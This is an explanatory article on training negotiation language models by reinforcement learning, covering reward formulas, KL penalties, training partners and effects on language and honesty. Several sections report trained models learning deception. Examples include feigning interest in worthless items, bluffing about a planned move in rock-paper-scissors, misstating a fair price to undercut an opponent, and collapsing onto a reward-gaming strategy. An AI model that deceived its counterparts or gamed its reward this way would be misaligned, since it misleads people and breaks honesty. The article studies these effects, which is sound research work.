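# Training dialogue language models by reinforcement learning to negotiate, and the effects on their language and honesty

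## Negotiating in natural language and the two ways to train a model for it

A negotiation dialogue model is a language model that bargains with a person or another model by exchanging messages in ordinary language until they agree on a deal or give up. Researchers train such models in two ways. In supervised imitation, the model learns to reproduce example dialogues written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model negotiates many times, and training makes the messages it wrote in the successful negotiations more likely. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) combined the two methods on small neural networks, and both are still used on the much larger models of 2026. The reward in RL usually depends almost entirely on the deal, so the model's wording, what its words mean and whether they are true can all change while its deals improve.

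### One item, one price

In the simplest negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a single item. The buyer's reservation price is the most they will pay, and the seller's is the least they will accept. Each party knows only their own. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses b for the buyer's reservation price and s for the seller's. When b is at least s, any price from s to b leaves both parties no worse off than if they had walked away. Economists call this range the zone of possible agreement, and its width, b − s, is the surplus that a deal creates.

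In a sample turn from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the buyer can spend up to $50, the seller has offered $40, and the buyer replies "I can only do $35". Suppose the item cost the seller $30 and the seller will go no lower. The surplus is then $20. At $35 the buyer keeps $15 of it, a surplus share of (50 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 0.75, and the seller's share is 0.25. At $40 each would get half. The shares always add up to one, so within the zone of agreement a better price for one party is worse for the other by the same amount.

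The buyer in this example cannot compute any of these shares, because the $30 is private. Much bargaining talk is meant to find out the other side's limit or to hide one's own. A buyer who opens at $48 reveals a willingness to pay at least that much, which gives the seller little reason to accept less.

Surplus share describes the deals that happen, while the deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The deal rate is hard to interpret. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) note in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* that it mixes up competence with agreeableness, since a model that accepts everything will close many deals. Some negotiations also should end without a deal. If the buyer will pay at most $30 and the seller will accept no less than $50, any agreement breaks at least one side's limit. About 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate are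 of this kind.

Xia, He and colleagues (2024) observed in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that the formula for surplus share gives the wrong sign in such cases. A buyer with a $30 limit who pays $40 has overspent by $10, yet (30 − 40) / (30 − 50) is +0.5. Xia and colleagues therefore divide by the absolute value of the denominator, which gives −0.5. Liu and colleagues use the same expression as the reward for their buyer.

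### Several items, and deals that waste value

When negotiators have more than one thing to divide, one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In the task that Lewis and colleagues designed, two people split a pool of books, hats and balls. Each person has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them.

In one of their examples, two parties divide four books, two hats and a ball. For Party A, each hat is worth 5 points and everything else is worth nothing. For Party B, each hat is worth 2 points, the ball 2 and each book 1. Two people in a hurry might split the items almost evenly, with a hat and two books each and the ball to B, which gives A 5 points and B 6. If A takes both hats and B takes everything else, A's score doubles to 10 and B's is still 6.

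A deal is Pareto optimal when no other deal would raise one party's score without lowering the other's. Going halves fails this test. Of the thirty possible ways to divide these items, only three pass, with scores for A and B of 10 and 6, 5 and 8, or 0 and 10. The last leaves A with nothing, so a Pareto optimal deal can still be unfair.

To find the better trade, at least one party has to learn something about what the other wants, and in this task they can learn this only through conversation. People often miss such trades. In the human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected, 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto optimal. In the remaining deals, nearly a quarter, one party could have scored more without the other scoring less.

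### The main test settings

Most of the experiments use one of four settings, or borrow material from them:

- Deal or No Deal is the item-division task just described, with 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers and a score of zero for both if they fail to agree.
- CraigslistBargain, which He, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, has 6,682 dialogues about real second-hand listings, where both sides see the listing price and only the buyer sees a target price set at 50, 70 or 90% of it.
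- FruitStand, from Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, has 4,232 dialogues in which the seller knows the quality and profit of each fruit and the buyer knows only their own preferences.
- AmazonHistoryPrice, from Xia and colleagues, lists 930 products in 18 categories and takes the lowest recorded price of each as the seller's cost.

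In FruitStand, the buyer's utility for a fruit is preference times quality, and the seller's utility is the buyer's utility plus the profit, on the theory that a satisfied customer comes back. In one scenario, apples bring a profit of 16 and oranges 11, but the buyer's utility is 8 for apples and 20 for oranges. The seller therefore scores 31 for selling oranges and 24 for selling apples. Under this rule the buyer's and seller's interests often coincide, which never happens when they bargain only over a price.

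Unlike the rest, AmazonHistoryPrice contains products and prices but no conversations, so a model trained on it has no human bargaining to copy. The older settings are still in use. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) train on both Deal or No Deal and CraigslistBargain.

### How a language model takes part

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a message, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special token that ends the turn. The other party's reply is then added to the text, and the model writes its next message the same way. The text begins with a private briefing that gives the item, the role and the limit or point values. In the earlier example, the probability of the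 buyer's "$35" depends partly on the "$50" in that briefing.

Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that weigh how much each earlier token matters for predicting the next one. A pretrained transformer has learned to predict a vast amount of general text before it is trained on any negotiations. Liao and colleagues started from a pretrained transformer called T5. The 2017 models of Lewis and colleagues were recurrent networks, an older design, and learned all their English from the task's few thousand dialogues.

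These systems are end-to-end, meaning one network produces the words of the reply directly from the conversation. The older alternative splits the work among modules. In the system of He and colleagues, a parser reduces each incoming message to a coarse label, a manager picks a label for the response, and a generator turns that label into a sentence. For example, if a buyer says that $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old television and asks "How about 150?", the parser keeps only propose(150). The manager might then choose counter(245), and the generator retrieves a suitable sentence from the human dialogues and fills in the price.

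In a modular system, RL can change the dialogue manager without changing how sentences are worded. An end-to-end model stores its strategy and its grammar in the same parameters, so an update that makes it firmer on price may also change its language. Most of the language problems reported in later experiments stem from these shared parameters.

Some recent systems separate offers from conversation but still use one network for both. Bergemann and colleagues have their models make binding offers through function calls and send chat messages separately, because a price in free text could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Training these models still affects the wording of their messages, since the same network writes them.

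### Likelihood and reward

Supervised imitation maximises the likelihood of the example dialogues, that is, the probability that the model gives to them. Since the model predicts one token at a time, the logarithm of this probability is a sum:

log p(dialogue) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, g)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and g is the private briefing. Every token carries the same weight, so a greeting counts as much as the figure that decides who gets the surplus.

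RL maximises the expected reward, the average of r(deal) over dialogues that the model helped to write. Liu and colleagues give their buyer a reward of (b − p) / |b − s| for a deal at price p, zero if the talks end without a deal, and −1 if the buyer breaks the required message format or offers more than its budget. The reward does not depend on grammar, courtesy or truth. It arrives only at the end of the dialogue, so training must spread it over all the earlier words. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising or lowering the probability of each sampled word.

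A model that faithfully copies human negotiators can still bargain badly, partly because it reflects average behaviour and, as Liao and colleagues note, not everyone is good at making deals. Lewis and colleagues found their imitation models "overly willing to compromise", and they point to a subtler cause, which is that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. For example, people in some position might accept 40% of the time, nearly always with the word "deal", and make a counter-offer the other 60% of the time, with replies spread over fifty combinations of price and phrasing. The most probable single reply is then "deal", although most people would have held out. A system that favours probable replies when it generates text will give in too often, even if it has learned the human probabilities perfectly.

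Large pretrained models tend to negotiate softly. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to pretraining that favours fluency and agreeableness over sustained pursuit of a goal. Hua and colleagues attribute it more to the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. Openness and eagerness to agree are useful in an assistant, but they hurt a client when the assistant volunteers the client's limit to the other side. The two explanations are compatible, and either would explain how a model can write flawless messages and still open with an offer close to its whole budget, as the untrained buyer in Liu and colleagues' study did.

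Imitation may still be a useful way to teach bargaining, because a developer can choose the examples. Bergemann and colleagues, for instance, first train on filtered negotiations that models wrote. If the filter favours good deals, the value of the deal affects what the model learns to imitate.

### Measuring the distance from human language

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of T tokens it is

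perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. The imitation model of Lewis and colleagues reached 5.47 on human dialogues held out from training. If perplexity rises after RL, the model has become worse at predicting what people write.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two models with each other. The usual comparison is between the trained model π and the reference model ρ, which is the same model as it stood before RL:

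KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. If the reference model accepts a certain offer half the time and the trained model accepts it one time in ten, the divergence for that choice is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. To keep the model near its starting point, many training recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence, called a KL penalty, from the reward. Tabacof and Joglekar use a multiple of 0.04.

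Both measures respond to any kind of change, so a buyer that has learned to refuse poor offers in perfect English will diverge from its reference model, as will one whose English has deteriorated. Lewis and colleagues make this point about their own perplexity figures, noting that a move away from human text may reflect different decisions about what to say, with no loss in the quality of the language.

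For that reason it helps to split "natural behaviour" into parts. Fluent language is grammatical and varied. Language has ordinary meaning when its words are used in their usual sense, and a model that writes "Deal" and then makes a counter-offer has lost some of that meaning without making a grammatical error. Damage to fluency or ordinary meaning is language drift. If the language stays ordinary and the model only makes different moves, such as lower openings or slower concessions, the change is tactical. Tactics can still be unlike those of any person, so He and colleagues asked people who had chatted with their systems, "Do you think your partner demonstrated reasonable human behavior?", and recorded the answers separately from the value of the deals.

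Honesty can change independently of all these. A falsehood contradicts facts in the speaker's own briefing, as when a fruit seller calls the worst apples the best. A bluff misleads the other side about the speaker's limits, preferences or readiness to walk away. Both can be fluent and sound human. He and colleagues encouraged their workers to embellish the goods, and one buyer in the resulting dialogues pleads for a discount on behalf of a very sick mother. The rules of FruitStand explicitly allow deception. A model that imitates these dialogues well will learn some of their dishonesty before RL begins.

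## How the value of a deal becomes a change in the model's words

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and Lewis and colleagues used it to train their negotiators in 2017. Newer methods differ in how they compute the credit for a dialogue and in how far one update can move the model, but they use the same basic step.

### One training step

The model in training, A, first plays a full game of Deal or No Deal in conversation with B, a frozen imitation model. Each model then outputs a division of the items. A's reward is the point value of its share, or zero if the two divisions conflict.

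Training next subtracts a baseline from the reward, here a running average of the rewards so far. No score in this game is negative, so without a baseline every dialogue would raise the probability of its own words, and a bad dialogue would only raise it less. Subtracting a constant makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all possible words sum to one.

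Each of A's words then receives a weight. For a word at position t in a dialogue of T words, with reward r and baseline μ, it is

w(t) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

The discount γ, which Lewis and colleagues set to 0.95, gives more credit to words near the end. The REINFORCE gradient is the average, over sampled dialogues, of

Σₜ w(t) ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, g)

The term ∇ log p is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log probability of the word A chose. A positive weight moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction. The sum covers only A's words, because B's words are part of the situation A responds to. Tabacof and Joglekar likewise leave the buyer's words out of the loss when they train a seller.

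Suppose A scores 7 and the running average is 5. The last word gets a weight of 2, and a word ten steps before the end gets 0.95¹⁰ × 2, or about 1.2. The human dialogues in this task average about 50 words, and the first word of a dialogue that long would get only 0.15. If A had scored 3, all these weights would be negative.

Suppose that ten steps before the end, A had a 0.20 probability of holding out and a 0.80 probability of accepting, and it held out. If training applied a step of size 0.1 directly to the scores behind these two options, a weight of 1.2 would raise the probability of holding out to about 0.23, and a weight of −1.2 would lower it to about 0.17. A real network uses the same parameters in many situations, so the update also shifts probabilities in situations that never came up in the dialogue.

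REINFORCE can only make the words a model samples more or less likely. It doesn't give the model better sentences to learn from, so it can't reward a tactic the model never tries. Lewis and colleagues trained their model this way on 4,086 simulated conversations, with one supervised update on human dialogues after every four RL updates.

### Why the credit is noisy

All the weights in a dialogue have the same sign, so if A scored 7 because of a firm counter-offer in its third message, training also raises the probability of its greeting, its small talk and any careless remark that revealed its preferences.

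Much of this error averages out over many dialogues. A greeting that has no effect on the deal appears about as often in good dialogues as in bad ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But a single update uses only a small sample of dialogues, and a greeting that happens to appear in most of the best ones becomes more probable by luck. B also draws its words at random, so A may get a high score just because B gave in early.

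Discounting is a crude remedy because it assumes that late words matter most. In price bargaining, the opening offer may matter more than anything said at the end, yet it gets the least credit. Discounting by the word also fails in longer conversations. In the system of Bergemann and colleagues, each round of bargaining adds about 1,100 tokens, and 0.95 raised to that power is effectively zero, so they give every token in a dialogue the same credit. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, describe the resulting difficulty that one reward at the end has to guide thousands of tokens across many turns.

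### Clipping and comparison within a group

Generating dialogues is slow, so it is useful to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, though, the model is no longer the one that wrote the batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with this by comparing each word's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If q is the ratio of the two and A is now the advantage (the reward minus the baseline), PPO maximises

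min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) sets ε to 0.2, so if a phrase started with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, the batch stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the batch stops lowering it at 0.08. The minimum in the formula still allows a correction if an earlier update moved the probability in the wrong direction.

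Clipping limits the change from one batch, but the next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping slows a change in language without preventing it. Ten successive rises of 20% would raise the same phrase's probability from 0.10 to 0.62.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the final reward from the conversation so far. The errors of such predictions can accumulate over long conversations, as *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, notes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It runs several dialogues from the same briefing and compares their results:

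advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four negotiations over the same item end with surplus shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the words in the last two negotiations more likely and those in the first two less likely. Bergemann and colleagues use groups of eight.

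A running average mixes easy scenarios with hard ones, so a score of 7 looks good against an average of 5 even if most dialogues from that briefing would have scored 9. Comparing dialogues within a group removes this source of error, because they all have the same item and the same limits.

A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that trivial differences between deals can change the model's wording as much as large ones. Shares of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 produce almost exactly the same four advantages as shares ten times as large. If all the dialogues in a group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that never reaches agreement therefore learns nothing, and in such cases Jiang and colleagues suggest better prompting or some supervised training first.

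The length of a dialogue can also affect how much each of its tokens counts in training. Bergemann and colleagues average over the tokens of each dialogue before they average over dialogues, so a token in a 600-token dialogue counts half as much as one in a 300-token dialogue. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens across all dialogues.

Standard GRPO still gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to calm upset users, notes that one conversation can contain both helpful and harmful turns, which the final reward does not separate. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues get around this by copying a conversation at a chosen turn. The model writes a different reply in each copy and every copy runs to its end, but the model is then updated only on the replies at the branching point. Since the copies share the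 same history, any difference in outcome comes from that reply or from what followed it.

Jiang and colleagues instead train a predictor of the final reward on finished conversations, then use it to score alternative replies at each turn. They tested this on six negotiation games with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with a version of GRPO that treated each turn as a separate problem. In Deal or No Deal, the predictor raised the average return, which also rewards speed, from 0.52 to 0.70, while the GRPO version reached 0.58. In CraigslistBargain, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.54. Crediting individual replies more accurately seems to help more when there are several items to trade than when there is one price.

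### The penalty for moving away from the reference model

The usual protection for ordinary language is the KL penalty. With π and ρ again for the trained and reference models, and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

This problem has an exact solution. If y is a possible output and r(y) its reward, the best policy satisfies

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

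*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. At the optimum, no small transfer of probability between outputs can improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the formula, which in statistical physics is the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work from 2005 and 2007.

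Training multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a seller can answer a question with a candid sentence or a bluff. The reference model gives the candid sentence a probability of 0.9 and the bluff 0.1. The candid sentence leads to an average reward of 0.3 and the bluff to 0.8.

At β = 0.5, the candid sentence gets 0.9 × exp(0.6), or 1.64, and the bluff gets 0.1 × exp(1.6), or 0.50. The bluff's new probability is 0.50 / (1.64 + 0.50), about 0.23. At β = 0.1 the same calculation gives about 0.94. The bluff's odds relative to the candid sentence grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β), since 0.5 is the difference in reward:

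| β | Factor on the bluff's odds | Bluff's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | about 268,000 | over 0.999 |

Developers often choose values near the bottom of this table. Tabacof and Joglekar use the value in the last row, and Bergemann and colleagues use 0.05 for their smaller model and 0.005 for the larger. The table is only a rough guide to what such values do in practice, because GRPO rescales the rewards and training normally stops well before the optimum.

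If two phrasings earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes "Could you do $35?" three times as often as "Would you take $35?", and both lead to equally good deals, the optimal policy also writes the first three times as often. In theory, the penalty therefore preserves ordinary wording where wording does not affect the deal. But it does not preserve candour when a bluff earns a higher reward. A fluent bluff is already fairly probable under the reference model, so the penalty for it is small. Discouraging it requires a different reward, such as one that penalises falsehoods.

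Gibberish needs a far larger reward advantage. Suppose a garbled message has a reference probability of one in a billion. To become as likely as the candid sentence, it would need a reward advantage of about 20.6 × β. At β = 0.1 that is 2.06, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.04 it is 0.82, so a garbled message that reliably fooled the other side could in principle become more likely than the candid sentence.

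### Where practice departs from the formula

Without any penalty, the objective does nothing to preserve variety. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed that maximising reward alone makes a language model's distribution collapse. If one output earns the most reward, the best policy always produces it. If several tie, any mixture of them is optimal, so which phrasing the model keeps can depend on chance.

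*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it. Even the theoretical optimum may be narrow, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that it tends to be when the penalty is weak or rewards are equal. A weak penalty magnifies the effect of small differences in reward, and equal rewards leave rare phrases as rare as before.

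Training may also fail to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network can easily learn to repeat one successful answer, since it only has to make each next token of that answer very likely. Matching the reference model's full variety among successful answers is much harder. With a small β, training can therefore settle on a few outputs, even though the optimal model would produce many.

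Conchello Vendrell and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened the penalty. They trained a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters to talk with an opponent before a round of rock-paper-scissors. The trained player could not choose paper, and the opponent did not know this. With β at 0.1, the trained player won 42% of rounds, and at 0.01 it won 52%. At 0.001 it won 58%, but it played scissors every time and largely ignored the conversation, so the higher reward came without the skill that the training was meant to teach.

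Wording can also change without any gain in reward. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their 31-billion-parameter seller at two learning rates, which set the size of each update. The run with the higher rate was about half as long, and the two sellers' scores did not differ detectably. But 30.3% of the higher-rate seller's messages began with the same three words, compared with 14.4% of the other's. If both had reached the optimum, their phrasing would have been the same, so the difference must come from the path that training took. With only one run at each rate, though, some of it could be due to chance.

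### Imitating the model's own best dialogues

Filtered imitation uses reward without a policy gradient. The model negotiates many times, a filter keeps the dialogues that scored well, and supervised training makes those dialogues more likely. The improved model then generates the next batch.

In policy-gradient terms, filtering gives every word in a kept dialogue a weight of one and every word in a discarded dialogue a weight of zero. If four dialogues earn surplus shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a filter that keeps above-average results reinforces the last two equally. It never directly lowers the probability of the words that led to the two bad deals, which become rarer only as other words gain probability.

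Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, applied this method to GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated model. Two copies of the model played 500 games of Deal or No Deal per round, for up to ten rounds. A player's side of a dialogue was kept for training if that player scored above the round's average. They also ran a cooperative version of the game in which each player's reward was the sum of both scores. Paid workers then played 1,175 games against the models.

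In the ordinary game, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of 10 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. In the cooperative game, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 out of 19 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. In a strictly competitive version, where one player's gain was the other's loss, scores against GPT-4 did not improve.

Most of this progress came from learning to reach a valid agreement at all. Training raised GPT-3.5's rate of valid agreements from 6.8% to 96.4% in ordinary self-play games and from 13.3% to 76.5% in games against people. When Liao, Tomlin and Klein excluded the failed games, the correlation between rounds of training and score against people fell from 0.29 to −0.04. The filter helps to explain this. The first-round average was 0.4, so any dialogue that earned even one point passed, and from these first examples the model learned much more about reaching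 agreement than about hard bargaining.

Dialogues in the ordinary game became shorter and used fewer different words, while those in the cooperative game became longer and kept or expanded their vocabulary. Both games used the same starting model and algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. Liao, Tomlin and Klein suggest that long arguments often ended without a deal and so dropped out of the training data, while cooperative players benefited from sharing everything they knew.

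The models also became more consistent. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found false or inconsistent messages in 27% of cases before training and 6% after it in the ordinary game, and in 24% before and 4% after in the cooperative game. These figures combine lies about point values with impossible proposals and offers that contradict an earlier agreement, so they cannot show whether deliberate bluffing declined.

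### Learning from pairs of replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons. It takes two replies to the same conversation, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and minimises

−log σ( β log(π(y₊)/ρ(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/ρ(y₋)) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's probability, divided by its probability under the reference model, grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected reply.

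In the earlier example, with β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the KL penalty raised the probability of the bluff from 0.10 to 0.23 and lowered that of the candid sentence from 0.90 to 0.77. Putting those values into the parentheses gives 0.5, the difference between the two rewards. DPO can therefore train the policy from preferences without a separate reward model. In a negotiation, the preferred reply can be the one whose conversation ended in a better deal. Standard DPO does not account for how much better the deal was, so a reply that earned one cent more counts as much as one that doubled the surplus.

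Conchello Vendrell and colleagues compared DPO, GRPO and an adapted form of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a filtered-imitation method designed for reasoning problems. Their version trains on every turn of the highest-scoring conversations. The trained model was again the small Llama-3, and its opponent was a frozen copy of itself.

The researchers used three games: ordinary rock-paper-scissors with conversation, Bertrand competition, and bargaining. In Bertrand competition, two firms repeatedly set prices and the one with the lower price takes the whole market, so both do well only if they keep prices high. Perfect cooperation would give each firm normalised earnings of 0.5. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a unit price. Bargaining power runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means a balanced deal.

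| Training | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Bertrand earnings | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |

STaR did worst throughout, and in bargaining it did worse than the untrained model. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suspect that a method that trains only on positive examples settles too early on the first pattern that works. They attribute DPO's lead over GRPO in the two economic games to the way DPO compares replies directly, but they tested neither explanation.

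The bargaining scores are also partly due to a weak opponent. In one published conversation, the seller had boots that cost $40 a pair to make. It opened at $30, with the claim that this covered its costs, and ended up accepting $8.33 a pair for 15 pairs, a loss of about $475. The buyer had learned to keep asking for a lower price, but a more competent seller would have refused.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues rewarded the model for the outcome of the game and added a bonus for steering the opponent into a position that the model could exploit. In early tests on the restricted game without paper, this bonus raised the win rate from 42% to 56%, but the model's messages became terse and unnatural. In one conversation its only message was "rock", after which the opponent played paper and the model won with scissors. The researchers then added a small bonus for messages that another language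 model judged natural. The win rate barely changed, at 57%, and the wording improved, but the model still bluffed. In a similar conversation it wrote "You know Paper beats Rock, right, lets play Rock" and then played scissors again.

DPO produced a comparable tactic in Bertrand competition. In one round, the trained model called $135 a fair price but set its own at $123 and took the whole market. Messages that kept the opponent's price high led to better results, so training made them more likely, even though the reward did not specifically favour deception.

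### When imitation bargains harder

Jiang and colleagues also found that filtered imitation helped little. When they trained the model on its own successful dialogues, its return rose only from 0.36 to 0.41 in CraigslistBargain and fell from 0.52 to 0.50 in Deal or No Deal. Their filter kept every dialogue that ended in agreement, however good or bad the deal, so it could teach the model to reach agreement but did little to teach it to hold out for a better deal.

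Imitation can change a model's bargaining a great deal when the examples are better. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on filtered negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and then applied GRPO. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, their 8-billion-parameter model captured 22.4% of the surplus before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after RL. The model had learned to hold out for good terms through imitation, and RL reversed that change.

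Holding out led to fewer deals. When the 14-billion-parameter model was the seller, imitation cut its deal rate from 97.3% to 49.3%, and RL raised it to 99.0%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which gives no surplus credit for walking away and some credit for almost any acceptable deal. For this seller, RL did raise what the reward measures. After RL, it captured 40.2% of the surplus in 99% of negotiations, an average of about 0.40 per negotiation. After imitation, with a deal rate of 49.3%, it would have averaged only about 0.34 even if it had captured 68% of the surplus in each deal, the highest share that any seller reached in any price range.

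## The training partner and the tactics it teaches

The reward for a message depends on how the other party reacts to it. If a model's practice partner gives in whenever the model makes the same demand three times, training reinforces repeating demands because doing so earns good deals. A person might walk away instead. Two models trained with the same algorithm and reward can therefore learn different tactics if their practice partners differ.

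The simplest partner is a frozen imitation model, usually a copy of the trained model's starting point. Because it stays fixed and replies in ordinary language, training is stable, but it tends to concede easily and to have habits the other model can exploit. A partner that learns at the same time can adapt to such exploits, but the two models may drift away from ordinary language together or develop habits that work only between them. A stronger fixed model, such as a leading commercial model or one already trained to bargain, makes weak tactics fail from the start. It still has fixed habits, though, and a model that never reaches a deal with it early in training has nothing to learn from.

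Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, give an exact expression for what a model loses when it moves from its training partner to a new one. Let R be the model's reward in a practice conversation. Let w be the probability of the partner's replies under the new partner, divided by their probability under the training partner. Then

loss = average of R − average of wR = Cov(R, 1 − w)

Both averages are over practice conversations. Weighting each conversation by w turns the second average into the expected reward with the new partner, and the last step holds because w averages to one. This requires the training partner to have some chance of making any reply the new one might make. The loss is large when the model earns its highest rewards from replies that the new partner would rarely give.

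Suppose a model insists on a demand worth 8 points, and its training partner gives in 80% of the time and otherwise walks away. The average reward is 6.4. If people give in only 30% of the time, the average falls to 2.4. In conversations where the partner gives in, w is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the covariance is 0.8 × 8 × (1 − 0.375) = 4.0, which equals the difference between the two averages.

### The frozen partner of 2017

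The first end-to-end negotiators suffered a loss of this kind when they negotiated with people. They were small recurrent networks with no general pretraining and a limited command of English. Lewis and colleagues replaced every word that appeared fewer than 20 times in the data with a single "unknown" symbol. When the imitation model talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data.

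Lewis and colleagues froze the partner during RL because the models' language had diverged from human language when both were updated. As a further precaution, they ran a supervised update after every four RL updates. With both precautions, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

A second measure changed even less. The researchers had each model rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a given point in a conversation, then recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. The average rank was 521.8 for the imitation model and 517.6 after RL, where lower is more human-like. By these measures, RL alone did little damage to the model's language.

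Lewis and colleagues also tested dialogue rollouts, a way of choosing messages that needs no extra training. The model drafts ten possible messages and simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each, writing both sides itself. It then sends the message with the highest average simulated score. Rollouts had a much larger effect on the ranking test, raising the average position to 844.1 without RL and 859.8 with it.

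The researchers tested all four versions against the imitation model and against paid online workers. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they were not.

| Model | Score against imitation model | Score against people | Deal rate with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
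| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL and rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The first two columns of scores count a failed negotiation as zero. RL raised the model's score against the kind of partner it had trained with from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. It got slightly more from each deal with a person, but more people left without a deal. At 6.4 points per deal, it would have needed to reach a deal in about 73% of its negotiations with people to match the 4.7 from imitation alone.

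The paper's introduction claims that agents trained with RL outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. For RL alone, this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded. The figures better support the abstract's narrower claim that rollouts produced the large improvement. Rollouts without RL scored 5.2 against people, the best result of the four agents. Adding RL reduced the score to 4.6, although that agent outscored its human partners, who averaged 4.2 because they also got nothing when talks failed.

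The version with both methods bargained stubbornly. Its conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and it often rephrased the same demand. This tactic worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in. Lewis and colleagues note that their simulated partner did not capture this preference well.

The models also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one negotiation over the four books, two hats and a ball described earlier, only the hats had any value to the model. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person objected, the model appeared to compromise by giving up the worthless books as well, and kept the hats. It scored the full 10 points and the person got 6.

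Lewis and colleagues call this deception and note that nobody designed it. They say people in the training data were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them would be unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but a system that optimizes for reward may still do so. They report "numerous cases" but no rate for any of the four models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

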